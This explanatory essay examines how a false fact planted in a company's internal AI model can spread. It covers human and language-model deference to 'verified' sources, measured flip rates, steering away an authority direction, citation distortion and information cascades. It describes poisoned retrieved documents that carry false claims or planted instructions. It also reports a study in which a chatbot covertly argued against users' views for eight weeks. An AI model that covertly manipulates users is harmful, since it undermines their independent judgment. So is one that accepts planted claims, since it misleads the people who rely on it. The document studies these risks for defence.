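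Another possible reason AI seems more persuasive than people is that people argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and they were persuaded more. Arguing back may be useful when an answer is false. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, true answers had an advantage only when people could discuss them. When the assistant stated an answer without giving reasons, people accepted false answers about as often as true ones.

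These one-line answers were much less persuasive overall. On the final question, they changed the minds of 17 per cent of participants, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. A short reply from an internal assistant may still be harmful, because these participants were about 95 per cent sure of a different answer, while the analyst who asked about the brake supplier had no answer of her own.

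Like the laptop study, these experiments measured what people did when they could not look anything up. Participants also earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in one sitting. People may be more careful when they could lose their job over a mistake, and they may learn things over months of use that they could not learn in five conversations.

### Why a hidden slant may move opinions so little

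A much larger experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

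Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by about 21 points. The study concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anybody into a persuasive conversation. The open conversation's effect fits the finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite debaters and others. Tadepalli (2026) asks in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* why such results have not been followed by visible persuasion outside the laboratory.

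The result is reassuring about politics, but it is weaker evidence about false facts at work. The covert chatbot could argue only when the user happened to raise the policy, whereas the open conversation presented the policy to everyone. The two groups therefore differed both in how much argument they received and in whether it was hidden, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. At the manufacturer, the analyst herself asks the question whose answer the attacker has corrupted.

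The analyst also has no existing view to defend, no feelings about whether a supplier passed its audit, and no other information about it. By contrast, Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against opinions people already held, and people can draw on their values, experience and the news when they think about economic policy. Jones and colleagues suggest that their effects were unusually large partly because people cared less about the answers to factual questions and were more willing to defer on them.

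The harm also accumulates differently. One false audit result is enough to lead to an order, while a political slant has to shift many people, or one person a long way, before it changes a decision.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on false factual claims. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a language model, which argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

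These were open conversations, so they do not show what a covert falsehood would do. Encouragingly, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and arguments for the conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote. This suggests that people do not pass on everything an AI persuades them of. But an analyst comparing three suppliers has to fill in the audit column, while people can choose whether to post about a conspiracy.

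None of these researchers planted a false fact in a tool that people used for their real jobs. The difference between opinions and facts could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has tested this directly.

### How often do staff check?

Outside the laboratory, employees can check an answer by opening the source document or asking a colleague. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often they do so comes mainly from workers' own reports in surveys, and the results vary widely.

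The calculator website Omni Calculator surveyed just over 400 engineering professionals and students, and nearly nine in ten said they verified AI outputs before relying on them (Allwork.Space, *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It*, 2026). Engineers may check more than most people because checking calculations is already part of their work, and a calculation is easier to repeat than a safety audit.

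Broader surveys suggest that workers are less careful. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults, found that 35 per cent rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66 per cent of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a survey in which most employees used AI regularly but admitted that they did not fact-check its results before using them at work. As in the laptop study, distrust did not reliably lead people to check.

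The surveys asked different questions, so these figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone who skipped a check once last year would be counted in the Melbourne group's 66 per cent, but could also truthfully tell Resume Now that she usually reviews what she uses.

Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or mostly redid only 5 per cent. These figures don't show how often workers checked the outputs, since a worker who verifies a correct answer will also leave it unchanged. But they do show that a false answer could reach a finished document with little or no rewriting.

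People probably overstate how careful they are when surveyed, because few like to admit carelessness about their work. The surveys also covered AI tools in general. Employees may check an internal assistant less than a public chatbot because their employer chose it, or more because its sources are easier to open. The incidents at Meta and Amazon show that engineers sometimes act on wrong advice, but not how often they catch it.

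"Reviewing" an answer can also mean different things. Reading it through to see whether it makes sense would probably have caught the advice to turn off the screen lock, but it would not have caught the false audit result. Workers would have had to compare that answer with the inspector's report, and the surveys do not show how many workers make such comparisons.

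## Do AI agents defer to sources that look official?

In the supplier example, a purchasing agent read in the analyst's memo that the supplier had passed an audit, and placed the order. People often accept an assistant's answer without checking it, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that most language models also defer to sources that sound official. How strongly they defer depends on the model, the wording and what other information the model has.

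### Why a model accepts what it reads

Developers train models to base their answers on retrieved documents and tool results, not only on what they learned in training. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) calls these documents and results "the sources the model is trained to trust".

Training can also teach models to prefer a source regardless of what it offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) produced this preference for one website by training models on choices in which that website supplied the better item more often than others did. If most of the official-looking documents a model sees in training are right, it could plausibly learn to trust documents that look official, regardless of what they say.

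An agent may also have no way to check a claim. Unless someone had connected the purchasing agent to the inspector's files, it had nothing to compare the memo with. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was given a reliable checking tool, used it every time and never adopted the false answer. Without such a tool, an agent has to judge a claim by how plausible it sounds and where it seems to come from, or decline to proceed.

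### False claims and planted instructions

A poisoned document may contain an instruction, such as to ignore the audit rule, or only a false statement, such as that the supplier passed. Developers train models to rank instructions by who gave them, so that a line in a retrieved document cannot overrule the operator. Kumar and Chopra point out that this ranking does not settle whether a factual statement is correct. An agent could refuse the document's instruction and still believe its false claims.

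Defences can have the same gap. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) found that a defence that detects and removes planted text missed false claims more often than planted instructions. The paper counts planted text as an attack when it is meant to settle a question that its source has no authority to settle. If the source has that authority, the paper classes a false claim as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. A company that tells its agents to consult an internal assistant has given the assistant that authority, so the purchasing agent could follow every rule about which sources to rely on and still order faulty brake parts.

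### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra measured this kind of deference in eight models. They asked trivia questions with two possible answers, and each question came in three forms:

1. The question alone.
2. The question with a note reading "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the correct answer.
3. The question with the same note, followed by the wrong answer.

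The note did not name the source or give any evidence. The researchers took the questions that a model got right on its own and counted how often it switched to the wrong answer after reading the false note. They call this the flip rate.

| Model | Wrong with no note | Wrong with the false note | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
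| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

OLMo-3.1 got over half the questions wrong with only two answers to choose from, so many of the correct answers it changed were probably lucky guesses. Guessing is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, which each got more than 90 per cent right on their own but changed 45 and 88 per cent of those answers, respectively, because of one unsupported sentence.

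The note had little effect on Gemini-3.1-Pro. Kumar and Chopra treat this as a real difference between models, because the same wording affected the other seven. Their scoring program could read only about 77 per cent of Gemini's replies, but that share was about the same with and without the note. They had no access to the model's internal workings and cannot say why the note had so little effect. The result suggests that a capable language model need not defer in this way.

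In a further test on the five open-weight models (those whose internal numbers anyone can download), a hedged note beginning "One source suggests" caused the fewest flips in every model, and notes citing a verified source caused the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time after a hedged note, 21 per cent after a more assertive one, and 66 or 67 per cent after notes that cited a verified source. Qwen3.5 correctly placed the French kings Louis IV and Louis V in the 10th century. It kept that answer when a note said the 11th century was "strongly suggested" and changed it only when the note cited a verified source.

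There was no evidence in any of the cases. The analyst may have made the assistant's answer more convincing to the purchasing agent, as well as to her manager, by stating it flatly in her memo.

An inserted note is an artificial test, so Kumar and Chopra also put the false endorsement inside a block of text presented as a retrieved document. Four open-weight models gave the wrong answer 41 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 to 98 per cent for the inserted note. The document test is closer to how an assistant works, though the researchers did not run a live search or let the models act on their answers.

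### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers increasingly train language models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts, but this training may not make models sceptical of sources. Kumar and Chopra had the user, who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure", endorse the same wrong answer as the verified source. The user's claim raised Grok-4.20's share of wrong answers by 0.8 percentage points, while the source raised it by 79.6. For GPT-5.4, the user's claim lowered the share by 3.1 points and the source raised it by 34.5. OLMo-2, however, responded about equally to both.

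"Pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", which could explain part of the gap. In a follow-up on three open-weight models, the prompt attributed the same words to either a verified expert source or the user. The gap shrank but was still between 20 and 50 points.

The researchers then looked inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts with a false source note, averaged those for prompts with no note, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, which can be pictured as an arrow pointing from "no note" towards "a source has endorsed this answer". They found a user direction in the same way, and then removed each direction while the model was running:

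h′ = h − α(h · v̂)v̂

Here h is the list of activations, v̂ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and α sets how much to remove. The product h · v̂, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far h extends along the direction. Multiplying that by v̂ gives the part of h along the direction, which the formula subtracts, leaving the rest of h unchanged. If h were (3, 4) and v̂ were (1, 0), then h · v̂ would be 3, and full removal (α = 1) would leave (0, 4).

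| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction mainly reduced deference to sources, and removing the user direction mainly reduced agreement with users. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion about OLMo-2, because removing an unrelated direction as a control had much the same effect. Their method never reliably controlled Gemma-4.

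The source and user directions are nearly parallel. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer and, to a small extent, who endorsed it, but they have not isolated the two parts. A developer who has stopped a model from flattering its users still has to test separately whether it resists false documents.

### Which sources carry weight?

The audit question differs from trivia because the purchasing agent could not have known the answer beforehand. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested models in a position closer to the agent's. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, buildings and organisations, and attributed the tables to invented sources. All the models favoured a table with a named source over one with none. Overall, they favoured government bodies most, then newspapers,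 with private individuals and social media users last, although repeating a claim could reverse this order. Most models usually chose one of the two conflicting answers even when they had the option of saying that the question had no answer.

Models also seem to defer more to human experts than to other AI systems. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models how friends, experts or other language models had supposedly answered a yes-or-no question. When told that nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading comprehension question, the models gave that answer 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when told the same of nine language models. With no advice, they were wrong 10 to 12 per cent of the time. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models rarely changed their original answer, but over 80 per cent of the changes were towards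 the expert's answer. If this carries over to company documents, AI agents could become more likely to accept a false audit result once it is copied from an assistant's reply into a memo under a specialist's name.

AI models also defer more to higher-ranking experts. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested this by adding a one-line endorsement to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54 per cent on one set of medical questions without an endorsement. Its score fell by about 2 points when the endorsement of a wrong answer came from a first-year medical student, and by 36 points when it came from a board-certified physician. Mammen and colleagues report that models designed to reason at length were no more resistant. However, they read each answer directly from the model's output probabilities instead of letting it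 write freely, so those models may have had little chance to reason.

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) had two AI agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One represented the general public and the other played an authority. Specialists, experts and mentors swayed the public's agent more than judges, foremen and managers, whose authority comes from formal position. The difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with Schuster and colleagues' experiment, where government bodies had high standing. A government registry is a natural place to look up a fact about a person, but being a judge doesn't qualify someone to assess prose.

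Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* and found that a source's relevance to the topic affected the models' choices. When asked to recommend papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health research and 19 per cent for computer vision. For each of 3,855 real news events, the researchers also gave the models one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

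When Khan and colleagues asked models directly which sources they rated highest, the rankings often differed from those implied by the models' choices. A company therefore could not rely on asking its purchasing agent how it treats the internal assistant.

These preferences can lead agents to pass over better options. Song and colleagues had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers, and compared pairs in which one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When a model chose only one of the pair, it typically chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time if that item came from a source it preferred and the better one came from a source it avoided. With the sources reversed, the figure was 2 per cent. Filling in missing information about the items weakened the preference, which suggests that models use the source partly as a substitute for that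 information. The preferences also differed between sources of the same type. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer.

These results are less relevant to the audit than the results on conflicting claims, because choosing a shop differs from accepting a fact.

### When the model can see the evidence

Labels had a smaller effect when models had the relevant evidence. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested five models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, the prompt reported, without giving a reason, that either another assistant or one specialised in the field disagreed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10 per cent of its correct answers when the other assistant had no label and 16.9 per cent when it was labelled a specialist. The specialist label increased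 reversals in four of the five models, but Gemini-2.0-Flash reversed less often and became slightly more accurate.

In a stricter test where both assistants gave the same argument, the label raised reversals by 4 to 6 points in three models and by about 2 points across four newer ones combined. These effects are far smaller than the differences between wordings in Kumar and Chopra's test, probably because the models could reread the excerpt, which the purchasing agent could not do.

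Changing answers improves a model's accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it abandons right ones. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right. If disagreement makes it abandon a tenth of its right answers, it loses nine, so it has to correct nine of its ten wrong answers to break even. Tang and Lin give a general formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, where *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *h* is the share of right answers that the model abandons and *b* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy rises only when *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). None of the five models reached that ratio when the specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 points.

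Models took some account of how reliable a source was said to be. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8 to 1.4 per cent.

### Would "our internal assistant" count as an authority?

None of these studies varied a label such as "the company's internal assistant". In one of Zhang and colleagues' settings, the model was itself a company's assistant, and the rules ranked the company's own records above material from suppliers and clients. But the researchers did not compare this with a setting that lacked the ranking, so their results do not show what effect an internal label has.

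The other findings support opposite guesses about whether agents would defer to an internal assistant. It is an AI system, and Bajaj and Tiganj's models gave other AI systems little weight, but it is also an official channel that cites company records. Its official status seems likely to count for more, since a downstream agent may receive the answer as a document or a tool result, with no sign that a chatbot wrote it. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving an agent the same false audit result under several labels and with no label.

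### The case for deferring

A model with a high flip rate can still be more accurate than one with a low rate. Companies connect models to documents so that the documents can correct them, but Kumar and Chopra counted flips only where the model had been right and the source was wrong, so following the source could only do harm. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time by itself and its source is right 99 per cent of the time. If the model always followed the source, it would have a flip rate of 100 per cent and be wrong on one question in a hundred, compared with a flip rate of zero and 20 wrong answers if it always ignored the source.

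Experiments that include good advice also show a benefit from deference. The physician's wrong answers lowered the small DeepSeek model's score by 36 points, while right answers raised it by 38. Bajaj and Tiganj found that expert labels increased the influence of correct answers as well as false ones. In both studies the advice was wrong about as often as it was right, which would be a very poor record for an internal assistant.

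The more serious criticism is that models defer to the wrong thing. Anyone can write the word "verified," and Kumar and Chopra's models had no evidence that anybody had verified anything. A well-behaved model would respond to a source's record and the evidence behind a claim, but flip rates alone cannot show whether a model does this. Kumar and Chopra propose testing whether models both reject false claims and use correct ones.

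As a remedy, the researchers removed a broader "authority" direction from the models, which cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent. Agreement fell less in three other models and hardly at all in Gemma-4. The researchers detected no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions, though the samples were small. They did not check whether the altered models still benefited from correct sources, so a purchasing agent altered in this way might disregard a genuine audit report as readily as a forged one.

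## How does repetition turn an unsupported claim into accepted fact?

In the supplier example, one false answer ended up in a memo, in the justification for an order and in a later answer from the assistant. Companies seldom publish the records that would show how often this happens. Scientists have to cite their sources, so outsiders can trace how a claim spreads through their papers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one claim through the medical literature from 1992 to 2007.

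### A claim about muscle disease

The claim concerned patients with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in the PubMed database that addressed this belief, and recorded which papers each one cited in support. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

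Only ten of those papers reported experiments relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

Greenberg identified three ways the claim gained authority anyway. The first, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to these experiments, 94 per cent went to the four supportive papers and 6 per cent to the six critical ones. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain this well, because the laboratory behind the supportive papers had also produced two of the neglected ones. The researchers who wrote one of these never cited its data again, though they cited other experimental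 papers on β amyloid 104 times. The bias was just as strong in 17 papers that proposed animal or cell-culture models of the disease, where 31 of the 32 citations to the experiments on patients went to the supportive papers.

Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. If five papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, nine citations create 20 paths that run through the review to an experiment, without any new research. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

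A single review article lay on 63 per cent of all the paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95 per cent. For other papers chosen at random, the figures were 2 and 8 per cent. A review summarises the original reports so that other people don't have to read them, much as an internal assistant does. If it leaves some of them out, its readers have little reason to look for them.

The third distortion, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. One part of the belief was that β amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle. Greenberg found this stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact in 27 papers, with 37 supporting citations. Nine of those citations, about a quarter, were to papers that contained no statement about the order of events.

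Other citations led to a real statement but strengthened it. One early experimental paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later article cited that paper but stated as fact that the deposits come before the holes that form in diseased fibres. It had dropped the word "may" although no experiment had confirmed the suggestion, a step that Greenberg calls citation transmutation. Dropping a hedge could also affect how language models respond to a claim, since Kumar and Chopra's models deferred less to hedged notes.

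Authors also misreported what a source had found. One study detected neither β amyloid nor the larger protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

The belief also helped researchers get funding. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded grant proposals that discussed the claim and received nine. Eight of these contained biased citation or invention, and some used an invented fact to justify the proposed work.

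Greenberg tested whether the claim's authority depended on the bias by altering the network so that every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, by the same kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages. This is good evidence that selective citation gave the claim its standing, though Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. He also chose the claim himself, and the results depend partly on how he read each sentence, although a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. One network cannot show how common such beliefs are, and Greenberg thinks that many repeated medical claims rest on sound data.

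### Five sentences about opioids

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a famous five-sentence letter about opioid painkillers, which reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients. About a third of them had received narcotics, according to a later *BMJ* editorial by Becker. The main problem with the letter was its scope rather than neglected evidence, since it did not cover people who take opioids at home for months for back pain.

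In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung and colleagues counted 608 articles that had cited the letter by 30 March 2017. Inverse reports that 439 of them, or 72 per cent, used it to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. According to The Washington Times (2017), 491, or 81 per cent, did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Some articles made much stronger claims than the letter had. CBS News quotes one as stating that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

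Anyone who looked up the reference would have found a real letter in a leading journal, with a real and rather large number. But people repeating the claim had left out that the number described only certain people. An internal assistant could cause the same problem without any false document, for example by citing a genuine audit of one factory when an employee asks about another.

The damage done by the citations is harder to measure. Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that Leung and colleagues believe this pattern contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. That is plausible, but commercial promotion of opioids could have increased both the prescriptions and the citations, and a count of articles does not show what persuaded individual doctors.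 The journal added an editor's note to the letter in 2017, 37 years after publishing it.

### Claims that become their own source

In the literature on myositis and opioids, a determined reader could still trace the citations back to an original document. Sometimes the citations are circular. Eric Randall described a well-known case in his 2014 *New Yorker* article, *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*. In 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's entry on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name as a private joke. British newspapers and a university press book then used it, and the Wikipedia entry later cited one of the newspapers as evidence for the name.

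Wikipedia's editors want a published source for each claim, and this claim now had one. Someone who checked the footnote would have found a national newspaper using the name and would probably have stopped there. The factory manager is in the same position when the assistant cites the analyst's memo.

Such circles now form around publications that do not exist. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, which Pam (2026) republished in part, the education researcher Ben Williamson describes a paper submitted to the journal he edits. It credited him with a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that he had not written. When he searched for the title, he found it again with a different journal, a different year and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. He has written with Piattoeva, but they did not write this article.

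Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined a non-existent work, attributed to the same pair, that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. He explains that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference in a paper's bibliography to a document, it may create an entry for the missing work, which then collects citations like any other. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, it said the work existed and pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited it.

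Tay does not blame AI for the whole problem. People have always copied references without reading them, and some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though these papers are of poor quality and he is not sure the dates are right. The same reference may also be repeated without copying. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, models assemble this reference from real authors, journals and keywords in a predictable way. Two researchers who never read each other's work could therefore get the same invented reference from a chatbot, and each would seem to confirm the other.

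### How many invented references are there?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence of how common invented references are, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles they could not find in any index. Misprints and obscure sources had always made some titles untraceable, so they used the rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

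The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, most of which otherwise cited real work. An estimated 78.8 per cent got past the moderators of one large preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

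A second audit also found a steep rise in fake references, but a much smaller number of them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that researchers at Columbia University found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million verified references in biomedical papers, and that the rate rose 12-fold between 2023 and 2025. By early 2026, one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The Columbia team compared each reference with the official record for its identifier. An invented reference may well have no identifier, and this method would then miss it, which probably explains part of the gap between the two audits.

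Neither figure measures how often people cite an invented work again, but Zhao and colleagues report a growing number of titles that match no real publication yet already appear as references in other papers. To avoid false alarms, they accepted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed consistent citations of the same title in several papers. An invented reference that enough authors had copied would therefore have passed their audit.

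Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect in corporate knowledge bases. They did not measure this, but the reasoning is sound. Anyone can look up a scientific paper's title in a public index, but most companies have no similar way to check a sentence in a memo.

Checking that a source exists would not be enough. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a document from an intermediary and then cite only the original. If one of the analyst's colleagues took the audit result from her memo but cited "the inspector's report", the reference would be to a real document, and it would look as if the colleague had read it.

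### Why sensible people follow one another

Carelessness and career incentives explain some of this repetition. Greenberg points out that adopting a popular belief makes it easier to publish and win grants. But he also suggests that the myositis literature might be an information cascade, which can form even when everyone is careful and nobody stands to gain from agreeing.

In an information cascade, each person follows those before and sets aside private evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, built a simple model of it. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, and at the start it is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues.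 The model then runs as follows:

1. The first person has nothing but her own clue, so she follows it. Everyone can work out from her choice what her clue was.
2. If the second person's clue agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both of them adopted. The third person now adopts even if her own clue is unfavourable, because the first choice certainly reflects a favourable clue and the second probably does. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out, and she is in the same position as the first person.
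4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted whatever her clue was, so her choice tells him nothing. He has the same evidence as she had and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

Everybody in this sequence reasons correctly, yet the group can easily be wrong. If adopting is the right choice, the chance that the first two people start a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1)/2, and the chance that they start a wrong one is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. With clues that are 70 per cent accurate, these chances are 59.5 and 19.5 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, the process starts again with the next pair. In the long run, the group settles on the wrong choice about 25 per cent of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a crowd of a thousand does only slightly better. If people in the crowd could see one another's clues instead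 of their choices, they would almost certainly get it right.

The economists Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with people. They drew from one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant saw one draw privately, heard the earlier predictions, and then publicly predicted which urn was being used. Correct predictions earned money. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where the draws made them possible, and some participants followed the earlier predictions even though their own draw pointed to the other urn.

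Later experiments gave mixed results. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and again observed substantial cascades, including in a version that rewarded people for conforming. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an expanded version with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10 per cent could make the deductions involved. They also cite an earlier experiment by Huck and Oechssler that conflicted with Anderson and Holt's results on crucial points. People do sometimes follow others against their own evidence, but perhaps not for the reasons in the model, so it would be a mistake to use its percentages as forecasts.

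### A clue against the assistant

In a special case of the model that resembles the use of an internal assistant, the person with the most accurate information decides first and everyone else follows immediately. Suppose employees believe the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, and each may have a private clue about the brake supplier that is right 70 per cent of the time. For instance, a buyer might have heard a rumour about the factory, or a mechanic might have noticed a rough casting.

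Log-odds are convenient for weighing such evidence because the contributions of independent pieces add up. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero for an even chance, positive above it and negative below it. A source that is 95 per cent accurate contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and a clue that is 70 per cent accurate contributes ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the supplier was equally likely to have passed or failed before anyone asked, the log-odds that it passed start at zero. The assistant's answer that it passed adds 2.94, and each contrary clue subtracts 0.85.

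| Contrary clues | Log-odds that the supplier passed | Chance that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.10 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | −0.44 | 39% |

It takes four contrary clues to outweigh the assistant's answer. Suppose four employees have one each. Each compares that one clue with the assistant's answer, concludes that the supplier probably passed its audit, and processes the next order without mentioning the clue. Together they have enough evidence to reject the audit result, but the company's files contain only the assistant's answer and records of four people acting on it.

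If a fifth employee treats each of those four people's orders as an independent sign that is 70 per cent accurate, she will add 0.85 four times and be 99.8 per cent sure that the supplier passed. She should have subtracted 0.85 four times, because the four people's own clues pointed the other way. Someone who reasoned as the model assumes would not make this mistake, because she would know that the others had merely followed the assistant. But she would still be 95 per cent sure, because she could not see the contrary clues either.

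The even starting point makes the answer easier to overturn. If nine suppliers in ten pass their audits, the starting value is 2.20 and overturning the answer takes seven contrary clues. But the example also assumes that employees act on whatever seems more likely. An 11 per cent chance of faulty brakes is a good reason to open the inspector's report, and an employee who opened it, or just told colleagues about her clue, would not be part of a cascade.

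Standard cascades are fragile because they rest on the clues of one or two early people, however many others join later. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single public clue, even one slightly weaker than a private clue, can break them. A cascade that starts with a highly trusted assistant is harder to break. After one public contrary clue, the log-odds in favor of the assistant's answer are still 2.10, so an employee with a second contrary clue of her own would still accept that answer. Three contrary clues would have to become public before an employee with a fourth acted on hers.

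### How far does the comparison hold?

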